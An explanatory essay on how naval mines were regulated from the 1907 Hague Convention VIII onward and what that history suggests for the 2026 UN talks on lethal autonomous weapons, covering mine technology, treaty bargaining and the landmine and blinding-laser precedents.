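# Naval mines and autonomous weapons: what the rules since 1907 achieved and what they teach

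## How naval mines work and why states began to regulate them

A naval mine is an explosive charge that a navy leaves in the water to sink ships or keep them out of an area. Navies lay mines more often to keep ships out than to sink them, according to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), the summary of a workshop of legal experts. Mines cost little compared with the warships they threaten, so weak navies have valued them at least as much as strong ones. Nobody aims or fires an ordinary mine. A crew drops it overboard and sails away, and it explodes when a ship touches it, which may be the same night or after the war is over.

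In October 1907, governments meeting at The Hague adopted the Convention relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines, known as Hague VIII. It was an early attempt to write rules for a weapon that acts without an operator, and it is still the only treaty on naval mines.

### The moored contact mine

The mine that most concerned the diplomats of 1907 has few parts. A metal case holds the explosive and enough air to make it float. A cable connects the case to a heavy iron weight on the seabed, called the sinker or anchor. The cable is shorter than the water is deep, so the case stays out of sight below the surface, pulling upwards on the cable. In the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, mines generally floated three to six metres below the surface on steel cables up to 500 metres long, according to Bunkermuseum Hanstholm's *Naval mine technology*.

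With a cable of fixed length, the crew would have to know the exact depth of the sea wherever it dropped a mine. Navies therefore developed the automatic anchor, which adjusts the cable by itself. Bagby (1925), in *Naval Mining and Naval Mines*, drew on his time as a mining officer in the US Navy to describe two versions. When a surface ship drops the mine, the case and anchor first float together, and no mechanism starts until they are clear of the churning water behind the propellers. The anchor then sets the case at a chosen distance below the surface. When a submarine lays the mine, the case and anchor sink to the bottom together. The case later breaks free and rises, drawing cable after it, until a device that responds to water pressure locks the cable at the right depth.

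The firing mechanism sits in horns that stick out of the case. Each horn is a cap of soft metal, such as lead, around a glass tube of acid. Below the tube is a small battery with no liquid in it. When a hull bends the horn, the glass breaks and the acid runs into the battery, which produces a current. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the current heats a platinum wire inside the detonator, and the detonator sets off the main charge. Without acid, the battery cannot run down before the glass breaks. The horn dates from 1868, and by 1914 it was the most reliable way to fire a contact mine.

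Any ship that bends the horn breaks the glass and sets off the mine, whether it is an enemy battleship, a grain steamer from a country at peace, or the minelayer that put the mine there. A contact mine also has a short reach, because a hull has to hit it, so navies lay many of them close together.

### The last human decision

Some mines keep a person involved for longer. In a controlled mine, the firing circuit runs through a cable to a station on shore, and Bagby described several ways of using it. Observers may plot an enemy ship's course and close the circuit when the ship is over the mine. The mine may instead signal the station when a ship touches it, and an operator who knows where friendly vessels are then decides whether to fire. Or the operator may leave the circuit closed, so that any ship that touches the mine sets it off, and open it when friendly vessels need to pass.

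An operator who watches the ship or waits for the signal decides whether to fire at a particular vessel, while one who leaves the circuit closed decides only that the minefield is live for the time being. With a moored contact mine, the last decision comes even earlier, when an officer chooses where, when and how deep to lay it. A drifting mine has no anchor, so the current also determines where it explodes.

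Controlled mines suit only harbours and their approaches, because they need a friendly shore, heavy cables, good weather and time. A navy that wants to mine the open sea or the enemy's coast has to use automatic mines. The treaty of 1907 addressed only automatic mines that fire on contact. Influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure, came later, as did homing mines, which release a torpedo or other munition at a target. Moored mines began to carry magnetic and acoustic sensors when the Second World War started, according to GEOMAR's *Moored mines*.

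### The Russo-Japanese War

Letts (2017) notes in *Naval mines* that some scholars trace the idea of the mine to fourteenth-century China and others to the siege of Antwerp in the sixteenth century. According to Bagby, all nations treated mines as defensive devices until 1904, much like fixed forts for their own harbours. This changed when Russia and Japan went to war in February of that year. Much of the naval fighting took place around Port Arthur, a Russian base on the coast of Manchuria. Both sides laid contact mines there, and also went out in darkness or fog to lay them where the enemy's warships were known to cruise.

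The results impressed navies. On 13 April 1904 a mine sank the Russian flagship *Petropavlovsk*, killing Vice-Admiral Makarov and 662 of the crew, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. In May a Russian minelayer put 50 mines across the path of the blockading Japanese squadron. The battleships *Hatsuse* and *Yashima* struck them the next day and sank, and Japan lost a third of its battleships. The first casualties, however, were two Russian ships that struck contact mines their own navy had laid in haste. The Russians then put off mining the harbour entrance until controlled mines arrived from home. Fear of mines could also change a fleet's course. In the battle of 10 August the Russian admiral signalled that drifting mines lay ahead and turned the fleet 45 degrees, though Bagby doubted that the Japanese had laid any.

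Most of the harm to countries outside the war came from mines that had broken loose. A US Navy memorandum, printed with the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906), estimated that the two sides laid 3,000 to 5,000 mines in and around Port Arthur. Their chains rusted or wore through, particularly in winter storms. If a chain broke close to the mine's case, the mine rose to the surface, where a lookout could see it in smooth weather. If it broke near the seabed, the chain's weight kept the mine underwater, where it drifted out of sight. Sailors reported some 100 to 150 floating mines to harbour captains on the China coast, which the memorandum considered a small fraction of those adrift. Many others washed ashore in Japan.

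The memorandum also lists 19 ships that derelict mines are known to have destroyed off China. Six were Japanese and one was Russian. The other twelve were from neutral countries: five Chinese, four British, two German and one American. At least three of the 19 sank in 1906, months after the war ended. The US Navy came close to one of these disasters in September 1905, when an American squadron steamed past the Shantung Promontory in northern China. An hour later, a merchant steamer on the same course hit a mine and sank in ten minutes, and 16 people died.

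China suffered most, although it was not a party to the war. Its delegates told the Hague conference in 1907 that mines had killed five to six hundred Chinese citizens who were going about their ordinary work (Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences* (1908)). Two years after the peace, the Chinese government still had to equip coastal vessels with gear for removing and destroying floating mines, and a great many coasting ships, fishing boats, junks and sampans had sunk regardless. Within two days of the delegates' statement, a New Zealand newspaper reported that hundreds of Chinese fishermen and sailors had died (Press' *The Peace Conference* (1907)).

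The figure of five to six hundred is the Chinese government's own estimate, and nobody can now check it, because many of the boats went down with everyone aboard. It is still plausible. The American list consists largely of named ships and does not appear to cover sampans or fishing boats. The way mines work also supports the figure, since a moored mine at its proper depth may lie well below the keel of a small boat, whereas a mine floating on the surface can hit a vessel of any size.

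In 1906 the Paris chamber of commerce raised the danger of mines with the French government, which asked Washington whether it would support an international agreement. The American secretary of state replied in favour. He wrote that making belligerents pay for the damage would not solve the problem, because no one could establish whose mine had sunk a particular ship. He added that no state at war could seek its own safety "at the expense of probable injury to a neutral". In their introduction to the treaty text in lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907* (1907), Schindler and Toman trace the convention directly to this war. They describe it as a compromise that the great powers reached after failing to agree on anything stricter.

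### Some terms from the law of war

During a war, merchant ships from neutral states, which take no part in it, may go on trading and crossing the high seas. Belligerents, the states at war, may stop these ships and search them for contraband, meaning goods that would help the enemy fight. In 1907 even the enemy's merchant ships were supposed to be safe from attack without warning. A contact mine cannot stop and search a ship or warn it before exploding.

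Other rules govern the attack itself. Under the duty of distinction, a commander may attack only military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction gives a definite military advantage. Enemy warships meet this test, but fishing boats normally do not. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack even on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Commanders must also take precautions, such as checking what the target is and warning civilians where possible. States spelled out these duties in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, but the articles of Hague VIII already reflected distinction and precaution.

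The rules on choosing targets are hard to apply to mines. A gunner can judge whether a ship is a lawful target before firing, but an officer laying mines has to make that judgment in advance for every ship that might pass while the mines are live. Rules on mines have therefore concentrated on what the officer can still control, such as where the mines go, how long they remain dangerous and who is told about them.

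A treaty binds only the states that join it, while customary law binds states because they generally follow a rule and accept it as law. The difference matters for mines because Hague VIII contains an all-participation clause, under which it applies only if every belligerent in the war is a party, and Russia has never joined. Chatham House treats the convention as customary law and so as binding on every state. Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, points to the clause and the small number of parties, and concludes that only the general principles behind the convention are customary. Under his reading, which seems the safer one, a state outside the treaty would still have to distinguish military from civilian targets and take precautions, but it would be much harder to derive an exact technical requirement from these principles, such as a time limit after which a mine must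 be harmless.

### Main events, 1904 to 2026

Hague VIII entered into force on 26 January 1910, according to the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty register (*Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, 1907). China joined in 1917. Navies kept using mines, and Letts lists extensive use in both world wars, Korea, Vietnam, the Iran–Iraq War, the Gulf in 2003 and Libya in 2011. In the Second World War, American aircraft alone laid more than 12,000 mines off Japan, according to *Naval Mine Warfare*, a US Navy history page. Letts also discusses the court judgments and unofficial manual that developed the law further. Chatham House describes the two Gulf incidents below, and Plotnikov describes the mines in the Black Sea.

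| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1904–05 | Russia and Japan lay thousands of contact mines; loose ones go on sinking ships in 1906. |
| 18 October 1907 | The Hague conference adopts Hague VIII. |
| 26 January 1910 | Hague VIII enters into force. |
| 1914–18 | Navies lay about 204,500 mines in the First World War. |
| 1939–45 | Influence mines come into use on a large scale. |
| 1949 | The International Court of Justice holds Albania responsible for failing to warn ships of mines in the Corfu Channel. |
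| 1977 | States adopt Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. |
| 1980 | States adopt the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). |
| 1986 | The International Court of Justice finds that the United States broke international law by mining Nicaraguan waters. |
| 1988 | A moored mine damages the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* in the Persian Gulf. |
| 1991 | A mine damages the American warship *Tripoli* off Kuwait, where Iraq had laid minefields. |
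| 1995 | Cambridge University Press publishes the San Remo Manual, an expert restatement of the law of naval warfare with rules for mines of every type. |
| 1997 | The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel landmines for its parties; naval mines remain lawful. |
| 2003 | The International Court of Justice finds the evidence too weak to prove that Iran laid the mine of 1988. |
| 2017 | A CCW expert group on lethal autonomous weapons meets for the first time. |
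| 2022 | Drifting mines endanger shipping in the Black Sea after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. |
| 4 September 2026 | The expert group adopts elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. |
| November 2026 | The CCW's parties give the group two more years and leave the instrument's legal force undecided. |

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though states still dispute the exact wording of the definition. The historian Dunley, in *Mines*, regards the early naval mine as the most basic form of such a weapon. States are discussing rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva, in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (the Expert Group), where the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

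## Choosing between a ban and limits on use

When governments met at The Hague in the summer of 1907, many people expected them to ban naval mines or put the strictest limits on them, but the delegates agreed on much less. The deaths off China had outraged the public in Britain and the United States, and Dunley writes that mines were one of the conference's most important subjects.

### The bargaining at The Hague

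According to Dunley, Britain pressed for a ban against stubborn opposition from Germany and the United States. Germany's opposition was expected, but the US position was surprising because American politicians and the public had condemned the minefields of the Russo-Japanese War. Dunley writes that the US government decided the advantages of a cheap and flexible weapon outweighed the humanitarian objections, and that this decision defeated the British proposals.

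Britain's draft would have limited the use of mines rather than banning them entirely. It would have outlawed drifting mines, moored mines that stay live after breaking loose, and the use of mines to blockade an enemy's trade. Belligerents could still have laid moored mines in their own and the enemy's coastal waters, and farther out off naval ports. Much of the argument was therefore about how far out to sea a navy could lay mines. Britain had an interest in keeping the high seas clear because it depended on seaborne trade and had more battleships to lose than any other country.

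Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, the head of the German delegation, warned against rules that war might make impossible to keep. He accepted that a belligerent who laid mines took on a heavy responsibility, but trusted naval officers' conscience and sense of duty to protect neutral ships. Sir Ernest Satow replied for Britain that the high seas were an international highway. Belligerents could fight there, but they had no right to leave it dangerous long after they had gone.

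Governments with small navies had reason to resist strict limits because they relied on mines against stronger fleets. The Ottoman delegation refused any obligation that might weaken the defence of the Dardanelles and the Bosphorus, and would not promise to convert its old mines.

The conference dropped all the proposed limits on where navies could lay mines. Article II kept a weak form of the rule against mining for commercial blockade. Most of the 44 attending governments signed the treaty, but Russia, China, Sweden, Spain and Portugal did not. Germany and France signed but excluded Article II. Britain signed with a declaration that an act of mining was not lawful merely because the convention did not forbid it.

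### What the governments agreed

In the preamble, as published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the governments wrote that the state of affairs made it "impossible to forbid the employment of automatic submarine contact mines", and that they would restrict and regulate them instead. They described the rules as provisional until they could find better ones.

| Article | Rule in brief |
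|---|---|
| I | States may not lay drifting mines that stay live for more than an hour after the layer loses control of them, or moored mines that stay live after breaking loose. Nor may they use torpedoes that stay live after missing. |
| II | States may not lay mines off an enemy's coast and ports with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping. |
| III | States that use moored mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping, try to make the mines harmless within a limited time, and announce danger zones they no longer watch, once military needs permit. |
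| IV | Neutrals that mine their own coasts must follow the same rules and warn shipowners in advance. |
| V | After the war, states must do their utmost to remove their mines and tell a former enemy where they moored mines off its coast. |
| VI | States that do not yet own mines of the required kind must convert their stock as soon as possible. |
| VII | The convention applies only between its parties, and only if every belligerent is a party. |
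| XI | The convention lasts seven years and then continues, but any state may leave on six months' notice. |
| XII | The parties must reopen the question before the seven years end, unless another peace conference has already settled it. |

The remaining articles deal with ratification and record-keeping.

The 1907 rules varied greatly in strictness. Article I banned certain mines outright, and a navy could comply by fitting a device that made the mine safe. Articles III and V would have constrained operations, but in them governments promised only to do their utmost. Article II prohibited mining a port solely to stop trade, but an officer could nearly always name another purpose. Article VI set no date for converting old mines, so navies could delay complying even with the outright bans.

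### Why the ban failed

According to Dunley, governments did not want to lose mines because they were cheap and effective. The major navies also expected their opponents to use them in the next war, so they developed mines and planned to use them too. He adds that an attacker can often deny having laid a mine, which makes it hard for any state to trust that others are keeping a ban.

The war of 1904–05 supports the claim about effectiveness, since no navy could ignore the loss of the two Japanese battleships off Port Arthur. But the explanation works better if it also considers who stood to gain. A cheap weapon that sinks expensive ships shifts power away from the navy that has the most of them, which gave Germany a reason to defend the mine and Britain a reason to want strict limits on it.

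The American record fits Dunley's account less well. He finds the US position surprising, and the United States had favoured an international agreement in 1906. But it could have done so without wanting a ban, or limits as strict as Britain's. It could want to protect neutral ships from loose mines and still want to use moored ones, and Hague VIII roughly combines these two aims.

The all-participation clause in Article VII is good evidence that governments worried others would use mines, since a government confident that its rivals would comply had little need for such an escape. Wartime conduct is a separate matter, but Dunley notes that within weeks of the outbreak of war in August 1914 the British cabinet was discussing the use of mines against neutral vessels.

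### Banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest

Most states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons favour what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would ban the weapons that nobody could use lawfully or acceptably and limit how armed forces may use the rest.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, has done much to define the two tiers. Its proposed ban would cover weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that deliberately target human beings, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

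The objection to unpredictable weapons is practical, because a commander cannot apply the rules of distinction and proportionality without knowing roughly what the weapon will strike. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will hit, or when and where. The objection to weapons that target people is partly moral. An ICRC expert quoted by Jurist said that they reduce human life to data and machine operations. It is also legal, because a soldier can stop being a lawful target in a moment, for example by surrendering or being wounded, and a sensor may not detect the change.

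For the second tier, the ICRC (2026) proposed in a working paper of 28 August that states limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. This would exclude bridges and lorries, which become military objectives only through their use.

Hague VIII already had two tiers of a sort. Article I banned mines that nobody could keep track of, and the other articles regulated mines that stayed where they were laid. That ban was easier to check than a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would be. An inspector can test whether a drifting mine goes dead within an hour, but nobody has agreed on a test for whether a weapon that runs on machine learning is predictable enough. Without one, each army would judge its own weapons.

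### The case for relying on existing law

Governments that oppose a treaty argue that the law of war already applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones, and that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution are enough. The fullest recent statement of this view is an American working paper of 4 November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, summarises the paper. The United States preferred a non-binding document because states could apply it at once, without ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

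Russia also holds that existing law covers autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, Russia cited an earlier paper in which it argued that the Expert Group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The American point about revision has some merit, since states never updated Hague VIII after influence mines came into use. A non-binding document would have been easier to update, but states would have had no obligation to follow it.

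The claim that existing law is enough looks weaker. In 1904 neutral ships already had rights on the high seas, and people in Britain and the United States thought that Russia and Japan had disregarded customary law. But there was no rule on how a mine should be built or how long it could stay live. Plotnikov's reading of the customary law on mines suggests that general principles alone may not supply one. According to Jurist, most governments at the 2026 conference took a similar view of autonomous weapons, maintaining that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

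A non-binding document could in principle also contain precise requirements, so whether states need more detailed rules is a separate question from whether those rules should be binding. The 2026 elements, which the Expert Group adopted on 4 September, provide some of that detail. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under the elements, states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area, and be able to shut them down where feasible. The elements also state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

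The ICRC wanted the two bans included and judged the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. After the group adopted the final text, the ICRC pointed out that governments had failed to agree on the content of any prohibition or restriction and had mostly confirmed general principles. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped from the final version.

### What governments asked for in 2026

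The elements then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Its main task on autonomous weapons was to decide what the Expert Group should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. On 13 November they had proposed that the group negotiate a new protocol, a binding treaty attached to the CCW, and deliver a draft within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of discussing them all again first.

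The conference also had before it a slower plan for a protocol. 日本時事新聞 compared the proposals with the decision that the conference eventually took:

| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven-state group | New protocol | Draft to the CCW's 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
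| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft to the CCW's 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision of the conference | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the CCW's 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The number of states that wanted a treaty depends on who counted and what they counted. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states called for a strict mandate to negotiate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. The same article cites an ICRC figure of more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes these as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, which is a looser test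 than support.

The largest number comes from a vote outside the CCW, in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority. On 29 October the committee called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. 日本時事新聞 gives the vote as 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The resolution did not commit anyone to a binding treaty, so governments that only wanted guidelines could vote for it.

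France and Germany both belonged to the 50-state coalition. Yet *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that during the conference France asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. It also lists Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel among the states that resisted binding rules. Counts of states "in favour" therefore somewhat overstate support, particularly among militarily important governments.

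### The Seventh Review Conference

Under the CCW's consensus rule, any one party can block a decision. Russia did so on the first day of the conference by objecting to the agenda. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so the talks continued informally. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union.

Løvold, who works on treaty advocacy at Lex International, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that early in the week a clear majority backed the plan for a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the plan's operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

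On Friday afternoon a new draft suggested a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed able to explain the term, since the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols. Overnight, as the supporters of a treaty made concessions, the text became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.

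At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still required the group to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 the draft contained neither, and an hour later the president of the conference, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, had a deal.

Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, and both governments did oppose binding rules. But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The final document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons. Treaty supporters could have let the conference fail but chose not to. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with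 nothing, Stanciuc reports.

### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The Expert Group must now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The instrument is to specify the principles and requirements of the law of war that apply to these weapons and how to implement them. 日本時事新聞, which read the adopted version, reports that the group must also consider whether states need to codify and develop the law further. The group's report to the CCW's 2028 meeting must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

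The group will meet in Geneva for ten days a year. In 2027 the dates are 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September.

The group's task in 2023 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The group now has to write the instrument, which is some progress. The instrument's legal force is still undecided, and the group must adopt its report by consensus, so any party can still stop a recommendation for a protocol in 2028.

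The Swiss government called the result of the UN talks a "significant step forward", Jurist reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

It is unclear how much of the two-tier approach remains. Thöni said the next stage would establish which weapons the law of war prohibits and which it allows subject to regulation, according to *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). That structure also has two tiers, but it is narrower than the ICRC's because it would sort weapons under existing law, while the ICRC wants new prohibitions. The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have supported the wider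 version, disappeared in the last hours.

### A ban inside the CCW: blinding lasers

The CCW's parties have adopted a ban by consensus before, in an October 1995 protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. No army had yet used such weapons in war, and diplomats often cite the protocol as an example of banning a weapon before it is used. It had 111 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞.

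Several things made agreement easier than it had been for mines. The ban is narrow. It let armies keep the lasers they relied on to measure distances and guide bombs, and it does not cover blindness that those lasers cause incidentally. Blinding lasers also had limited military value, since other weapons could already disable an enemy soldier. The United States, the strongest potential objector, had dropped its opposition shortly before the conference.

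Autonomous weapons meet few of these conditions. Bot Mutiny reports that Brazil's delegate told the 2026 conference they are already in use. Mines were also in use before anyone discussed banning them in 1907, and had sunk battleships three years earlier. The countries investing most in autonomous weapons are among those resisting a treaty. Countries might still agree by consensus to a narrow ban on weapons that the major armies do not want. Unpredictable weapons are the most likely candidate because commanders have little use for weapons they cannot trust, but even that ban did not get into the 2026 elements.

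### A ban outside the CCW: anti-personnel landmines

States treated landmines differently. In May 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened its rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. That October Canada invited other states to conclude one by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft, and states could make decisions by a two-thirds majority at the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. The United States left after failing to get the exceptions it wanted. That December, 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention.

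Landmines were very cheap and armies all over the world had used them, yet more than 160 states gave them up and have destroyed over 55 million from their stockpiles. This seems to contradict Dunley, but his second point, about what each side expects of the others, explains it better. Most of the states that joined the ban did not expect to fight a neighbour that would use landmines against them. Russia, China and the United States, which valued the weapon more, stayed out.

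After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where Russian forces laid landmines on a vast scale, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland reassessed the threat and decided to leave the Ottawa Convention. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five countries border Russia, and their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that a likely attacker was free to use. Dunley attributes the same reasoning to the navies before 1914.

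Campaigners now want to repeat the Ottawa route for autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urged supporters to take the issue elsewhere, and Løvold reached the same conclusion. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who helped negotiate earlier bans, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The landmine negotiations suggest this is realistic, provided no single state has a veto.

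Japan argued the opposite in a 2024 submission to the UN, saying that rules would be effective only if all the relevant states took part, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 notes that a treaty without Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. Finland and Poland have just acted on similar reasoning. Given the 163 votes at the UN, many states would probably sign a treaty outside the CCW. But a government gives up no military advantage by voting for a resolution, and the states with most reason to fear an autonomous attack may be the first to stay out or withdraw.

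## Defining the weapons the rules cover

To ban a weapon or limit its use, governments have to say which weapon they mean. The delegates of 1907 wrote rules for "automatic submarine contact mines", and within a few decades navies were laying mines that did not fit that name. By contrast, the Expert Group's one-paragraph description of an autonomous weapon is so broad that it may cover some naval mines, although delegates had missiles and air defences in mind for much of the final debate.

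### The "automatic submarine contact mine"

The full title of Hague VIII is the *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). None of its thirteen articles defines the weapon, so the convention's scope depends on the ordinary meaning of "automatic submarine contact mines."

The word "automatic" excludes controlled mines, which a person fires. The distinction is clear when an observer on shore watches a ship and closes the circuit. It is less clear when the operator leaves the circuit closed all night, one of the methods Bagby described, because the mine then explodes on contact, like an automatic mine, but someone can still switch it off. The same question arises with newer mines listed by Chatham House, which a navy can deactivate and reactivate from a distance with coded sound signals.

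"Submarine" here means underwater, which excludes landmines. The delegates evidently used the word loosely, because Article I covers unanchored mines, many of which float on the surface and would be excluded by a strict reading. Even a loose reading would hardly cover a boat packed with explosives.

"Contact" is the most restrictive of the four. It leaves out every mine that fires while the ship is still some distance away.

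In 1907 the word "mine" had only recently settled into its modern meaning. In the American Civil War, sailors called moored explosive charges torpedoes. By 1907 a torpedo was a weapon that drives itself through the water, and the delegates gave it one line in Article I. Nasu and Letts (2020) write in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* that the delegates hardly discussed torpedoes except to distinguish them from mines. The distinction was practical, because engineers could make a torpedo harmless after it missed, whereas an anchored mine stayed dangerous indefinitely.

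The articles also distinguish "anchored" from "unanchored" mines. A mine that lies on the seabed under its own weight fits neither description well. It has no cable to break and does not drift, so the two bans on mines in Article I would have little bearing on it even if they were not limited to "contact" mines.

The rule on torpedoes has aged better. The delegates wrote nothing about how a torpedo steers or what makes it explode, so the rule applies to a modern torpedo with sonar as well as it did to those of 1907.

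### Mines that fire without contact

An influence mine fires when its sensors detect the disturbance a ship causes around it. Many influence mines lie on the seabed, where they normally work only in water less than 200 metres deep, according to Chatham House.

A magnetic mine detects the distortion that a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field. In the magnetic mines that Germany laid off Britain in the autumn of 1939, a passing hull tilted a magnetised needle until it closed the firing circuit. Other designs use a coil of wire, in which a changing magnetic field produces a small current, so the mine reacts to how fast the field changes. In November 1939 a German aircraft dropped a mine on the mudflats at Shoeburyness, in the Thames estuary, and a British team took it apart and worked out how it fired. The British then ran electric cables around their ships to cancel much of the hulls'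 magnetism.

An acoustic mine has an underwater microphone that picks up the noise of propellers and engines. A pressure mine has a flexible membrane that moves when a ship passes, because water speeds up beneath a moving hull and lowers the pressure on the seabed. Minesweepers can set off acoustic and magnetic mines by towing a noisemaker or a magnetic cable, but it is hard to imitate the pressure change under a large ship without using a large ship. Waves can also change the pressure, so designers usually pair the pressure sensor with a magnetic or acoustic one and have the mine fire only if both respond at about the same time.

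Many influence mines also have a ship counter, which lets a chosen number of ships pass before the mine fires. If the minelayer sets it to seven, a minesweeper may cross the channel six times without result, the port may reopen, and the eighth vessel may be sunk. The counter makes sweeping slower and less certain because the crew never knows how many passes are enough. For merchant captains, the safe passage of earlier ships is little evidence that the channel is clear. The counter registers any ship that the sensors detect, including a neutral one.

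Influence mines can still be more selective than contact mines. A wooden fishing boat has very little magnetism and a small engine, so an influence mine set for large steel ships may not respond to it, whereas a contact mine near the surface would sink it. The sensors are much less useful for telling a warship from a tanker of similar size, and they give no direct information about whose ship it is.

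A homing mine sends a weapon after the ship. The American CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was a capsule moored in deep water with a lightweight anti-submarine torpedo inside. The US Navy brought it into service around 1979 and has since retired it. The capsule listened for submarines, filtered out surface ships, and released the torpedo when it detected a submarine's acoustic signature (the pattern of sound it makes). The torpedo then searched for the submarine with its own sonar and steered towards it. A contact mine has to be in the ship's path, but a CAPTOR could attack a submarine roughly a kilometre away, so a navy needed far fewer of them to close a strait. Chatham House classes such weapons as "rising mines", which navies can moor in water as deep as 2,000 metres.

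### Whether Hague VIII covers influence mines

Read literally, the 1907 convention does not cover magnetic mines. Chatham House's legal experts concluded that it applies only to automatic contact mines and torpedoes, and that customary law governs more advanced types. On the literal reading, a navy could set magnetic mines adrift and leave them live for weeks without breaching Article I, or mine an enemy port with them purely to stop trade without breaching Article II.

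The best case for a wider reading rests on the treaty's purpose. In the preamble, governments said they wanted to make peaceful shipping as safe as possible in wartime, and a magnetic mine endangers a merchant crew as much as a contact mine does. The delegates of 1907 probably used "contact" to distinguish mines that a ship sets off from mines that a person fires, since influence mines were not yet in use. Nasu and Letts reason similarly about another 1907 convention, which is one source of today's legal definition of a warship. Under that definition a warship has a crew, but they find no evidence that the drafters meant to exclude uncrewed vessels, because the question never arose.

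That argument is weaker for mines. Governments used the phrase "automatic contact mines" throughout the operative articles, and several had fought hard to keep their obligations narrow. It would be a stretch to hold them to a version of the treaty without the word "contact".

Customary law is the stronger basis for applying the convention's basic restrictions to naval mines in general. Nasu and Letts find that these restrictions now apply that broadly, citing the International Court of Justice's judgments on the Corfu Channel and Nicaragua, along with American, British and German military manuals. The San Remo Manual defines a mine without mentioning the trigger, as an explosive device laid in the water, on the seabed or beneath it to damage or sink ships or keep them out of an area. NATO's definition is almost identical, and according to Chatham House, international law itself has no definition.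 Nasu and Letts conclude that the law now depends much more on how a navy uses its mines than on how the mines work.

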